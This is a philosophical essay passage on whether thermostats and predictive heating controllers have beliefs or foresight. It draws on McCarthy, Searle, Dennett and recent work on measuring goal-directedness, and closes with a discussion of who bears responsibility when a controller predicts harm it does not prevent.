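The philosopher John Searle thought the theory behind McCarthy's thermostat example was wrong because it implied that thermostats have beliefs. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and a theory that denies this can't explain what distinguishes minds from everything else. He accepted that we *say* thermostats perceive changes in temperature, but he considered this a metaphor that comes naturally because tools serve our purposes.

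McCarthy replied that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machines. A car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to find beliefs to ascribe to it. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if sets never had more than one member, but a good number system includes 0 and 1 anyway. Likewise, a theory of belief should cover the simplest case even if that case is uninteresting.

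This answers the charge that belief is now everywhere, but Searle could still insist that thermostats clearly have no beliefs. A defender of minimal foresight can agree with him, because the claim about the controller depends only on whether a device computes later temperatures. The thermostat, the heat anticipator and the car don't, so the claim excludes them.

Searle would presumably exclude the controller as well. In his best-known argument, a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding any of them. We can adapt this to the cold room by imagining a clerk who receives a slip of paper marked −5, follows a recipe, writes down −2 and −1 along the way, and hands back a 3. The clerk has no idea that the numbers concern a room, and so foresees nothing about it. McCarthy replied to the original argument that the person is distinct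 from the process the person carries out, and that only the process might understand Chinese.

I think McCarthy is right that the clerk's ignorance doesn't settle the matter, since a clerk who is a small part of a weather service may not know tomorrow's weather either. But this only blocks Searle's conclusion. The reason to think the process predicts the room's temperature is still that its numbers control the heating and can turn out wrong, whereas a clerk with no thermometer and no heater would only be doing arithmetic.

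### Useful to whom?

If a thermostat has beliefs only because it is useful to say so, then whether it has them seems to depend on who is asking. A child may need to hear that the thermostat thinks the room is hot, but an engineer doesn't. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MacDermott and colleagues' measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

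One of their arguments is that there is no definite level of detail at which to describe a goal. The mouse could be said to want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. The heating example has the same problem. If we suppose that the controller's goal is to switch the heater on whenever the forecast is cold, its score is again 0.69, although this goal doesn't mention the room. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, go further and show that, in their framework, *every* system has some description in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial, and most have many.

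Dennett argues that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order. Likewise, someone who traced every voltage in the heating computer could miss that a different solver or processor would have started the heating just as early because of the same forecast.

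This reply is effective against the charge that any description will do, because how well a description fits is a matter of fact. It is less effective against the problem of grain, since several descriptions may fit equally well, and Dennett accepts that there may then be no fact about which is right.

It is better to look inside an MPC controller. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this helps with neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. A network trained to imitate an MPC controller might be just as opaque, but we can read the controller's own program. We can find out that it computes later temperatures and acts on them without asking whether it is useful to say so. The case for its foresight is therefore stronger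 if it relies on McCarthy's attention to internal states than on Dennett's test of predictability, although the table then no longer qualifies as having foresight.

### Concern and responsibility

"Foresight" is usually a word of praise. When we say that someone had the foresight to save for retirement, we partly mean that they cared about their later years. We also blame people for harm they foresaw and did nothing about. A refinery controller cares about nothing, so saying that it has foresight may suggest far more than anyone intends.

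Suppose a controller's log shows that it predicted a tank overflow 40 minutes ahead but did not prevent it, because an engineer had set the penalty for overflowing too low. We would blame a night operator who saw the overflow coming and did nothing, but blaming the controller would be pointless and could draw attention away from the engineer.

McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time and refused to argue with people who said that a machine must also do something else before it can have any. He thought that judging a machine morally would require ascribing to it beliefs about whether its actions harm someone, and perhaps giving it a place in some kind of society. No machine in 1979 had such beliefs. The refinery controller doesn't have them either, because its variables include the level in the tank but nothing about the people nearby.

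Chiappetta and Mahari draw their criteria from the ones courts and philosophers use to infer a person's intentions, but without requiring consciousness. They also regard a system's planning depth as something its designers choose and can therefore control. This suggests that the more foresight a controller has, the more we should demand of the people who build and run it.

Engineers needed a word for stored data, and "memory" lost its human associations when applied to computers. "Foresight" could lose them too, but engineers already have "prediction" for what the controller does, a word that doesn't suggest concern. That is a good reason to be careful with "foresight", though it doesn't show that the minimal claim is false. An accident report should say that the controller predicted the overflow and who set the penalty.
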